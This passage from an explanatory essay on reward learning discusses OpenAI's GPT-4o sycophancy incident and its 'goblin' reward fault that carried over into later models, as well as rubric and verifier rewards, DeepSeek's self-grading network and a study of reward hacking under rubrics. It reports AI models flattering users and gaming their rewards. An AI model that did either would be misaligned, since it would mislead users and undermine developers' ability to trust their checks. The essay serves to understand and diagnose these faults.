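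It is uncertain how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report training a version without the new signal. It is also unclear how new the signal was, since the company's first statement describes ratings as part of how it normally shapes its models. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, a collection of outside reactions, quotes Ryan Lowe, a leader of the InstructGPT work, who considered any use of thumbs-up data risky. OpenAI defended the signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Both can be right, because a thumbs-down may be a more reliable sign of a bad answer than a thumbs-up is of a good one.

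### Goblins

A second case from OpenAI is less serious but much better diagnosed. From GPT-5.1 onwards, its models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures increasingly often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which was meant to make answers playful. Answers in this personality made up 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per answer as in the rest.

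The investigators then took answers the model had produced during training and, within each task, compared the rewards of those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the rewards of those that did not. The Nerdy reward tended to score answers containing either word higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets they examined. This preference resembles the small weight on speed that made the simulated arm in Reacher spin.

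The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only with it. OpenAI also found many creature words in the example answers used to train GPT-5.5. It attributes the spread to a loop in which a reward makes a phrase more common, the model's answers become training examples, and the phrase becomes more common still. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. The effects of a faulty reward can therefore spread to a later model through its training data.

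Other developers could use the same test, because comparing rewards for similar answers doesn't require knowing the true reward. But they would first have to suspect a particular word, and sycophancy is harder to search for than "goblin". The case is also only indirect evidence about learning from human comparisons, because OpenAI does not say whether it fitted the Nerdy reward to human choices, wrote it as instructions for a grader, or produced it in some other way. OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered the training data, so a later decline in the use of "goblin" would not show which measure had worked.

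Both accounts come from OpenAI, which chose what to investigate and publish. They show that such faults can pass a large developer's checks, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens there or at other companies.

### Program checks and written criteria

By late 2026, a reward model fitted to comparisons is one of several ways to reward a language model. If a task has a checkable answer, as in mathematics and programming, a program can compare the result with a known solution or run tests. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough (2026)* notes that the designer must still decide what to reward besides correctness, such as style or length, and by how much. Designers have thus partly returned to writing rewards by hand and again face the problem of choosing terms and weights.

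Many developers and researchers now use rubrics for tasks without a checkable answer. A rubric is a list of criteria for a particular prompt. If a user wants a message to comfort a friend who has lost a job, the rubric might require the message to acknowledge the loss, avoid minimising it and offer practical help. A language model grades the answer on each criterion, and a program combines the grades into a reward.

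*DeepSeek-V4 (2026)*, a technical report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, says the company no longer uses reward models like InstructGPT's, which output only a number. For tasks that are easy to check, DeepSeek uses rules or test cases. For the others, it uses rubrics and a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before it judges an answer. The same network writes and grades the answers, and DeepSeek trains it to do both. The company reports better performance with minimal human annotation, and attributes this to the network's ability to apply its own reasoning when grading.

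Using one network for both writing and grading also carries a risk. If the network doesn't recognise a certain mistake, it may make that mistake when writing and miss it when grading. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that models and their evaluators can develop shared blind spots as they adapt to each other. DeepSeek considers its scoring highly robust, but the resulting model's good performance does not rule out such blind spots.

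DeepSeek's choice does not show what other companies do. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training (2026)* cites reports from DeepSeek, Xiaomi and another developer as signs that rubrics, written verdicts and program checks matter in large-scale training. OpenAI's 2025 account describes a mixture of signals, including whether users like the answers. Preference reward models are clearly no longer the standard method for every task, but these documents do not show that most developers have abandoned them.

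Human comparisons also remain useful for training the graders. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training (2026)* trains one model to write rubrics and another to apply them, and rewards both when the verdict matches a recorded preference. If the people who made the comparisons liked flattery, this procedure would reward rubrics and verdicts that favour flattery.

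When a grader chooses between two responses, agreement with a person's choice is weak evidence that it judged well, because there are only two possible verdicts. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared graders' written reasons with those of people. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed reasons for 26 percent of its correct verdicts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so for 34 percent. In one example, a grader correctly preferred one account of the causes of the French Revolution, but it praised the account's structure and said both accounts were factually correct, although the other contained errors. The percentages are approximate because a language model compared the reasons, and it agreed with the researchers' own labels on roughly nine in ten of 49 test cases. When the researchers also rewarded graders for giving reasons similar to a person's, both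 the reasons and the verdicts improved.

None of these alternatives prevents reward hacking. A program that checks only the final answer gives a lucky guess with invented reasoning the same reward as a sound derivation. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning (2026)* found that judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. The gains were mainly on criteria that check whether something is present, such as completeness. A more accurate grader didn't solve this when the rubric omitted an important kind of fault. In the comforting message example, a model could include an acknowledgement, a reassurance and an offer of help, and still write something no friend would want to receive.

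### Encoders and dynamics models in cars and robots

These accounts all concern language models, so they do not show how often an encoder or dynamics model trained without rewards fails in a car or robot in daily use. The evidence on that question described so far comes from simulations and a few laboratory trials.

Experience with language models carries over only partly to physical environments. A language model receives the whole prompt, whereas a camera may miss details such as a screw on a drawer's rail. InstructGPT was also trained without predicting how actions would affect the environment, so its success is not evidence that planning with a learned dynamics model is safe.

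A developer of such a robot could still investigate a failure without knowing the true reward. If the robot had stored its camera images, the developer could check whether the screw was visible in them. The developer could then run the images through the encoder and probe the representation for the screw, as Anand and colleagues did for objects in Atari games. If the probe detects the screw, the encoder kept the information, and the fault probably lies in the dynamics model, the reward model or the planner. Comparing the drawer's predicted movement with its recorded movement would then show whether the dynamics model predicted the jam and the robot closed the drawer anyway.
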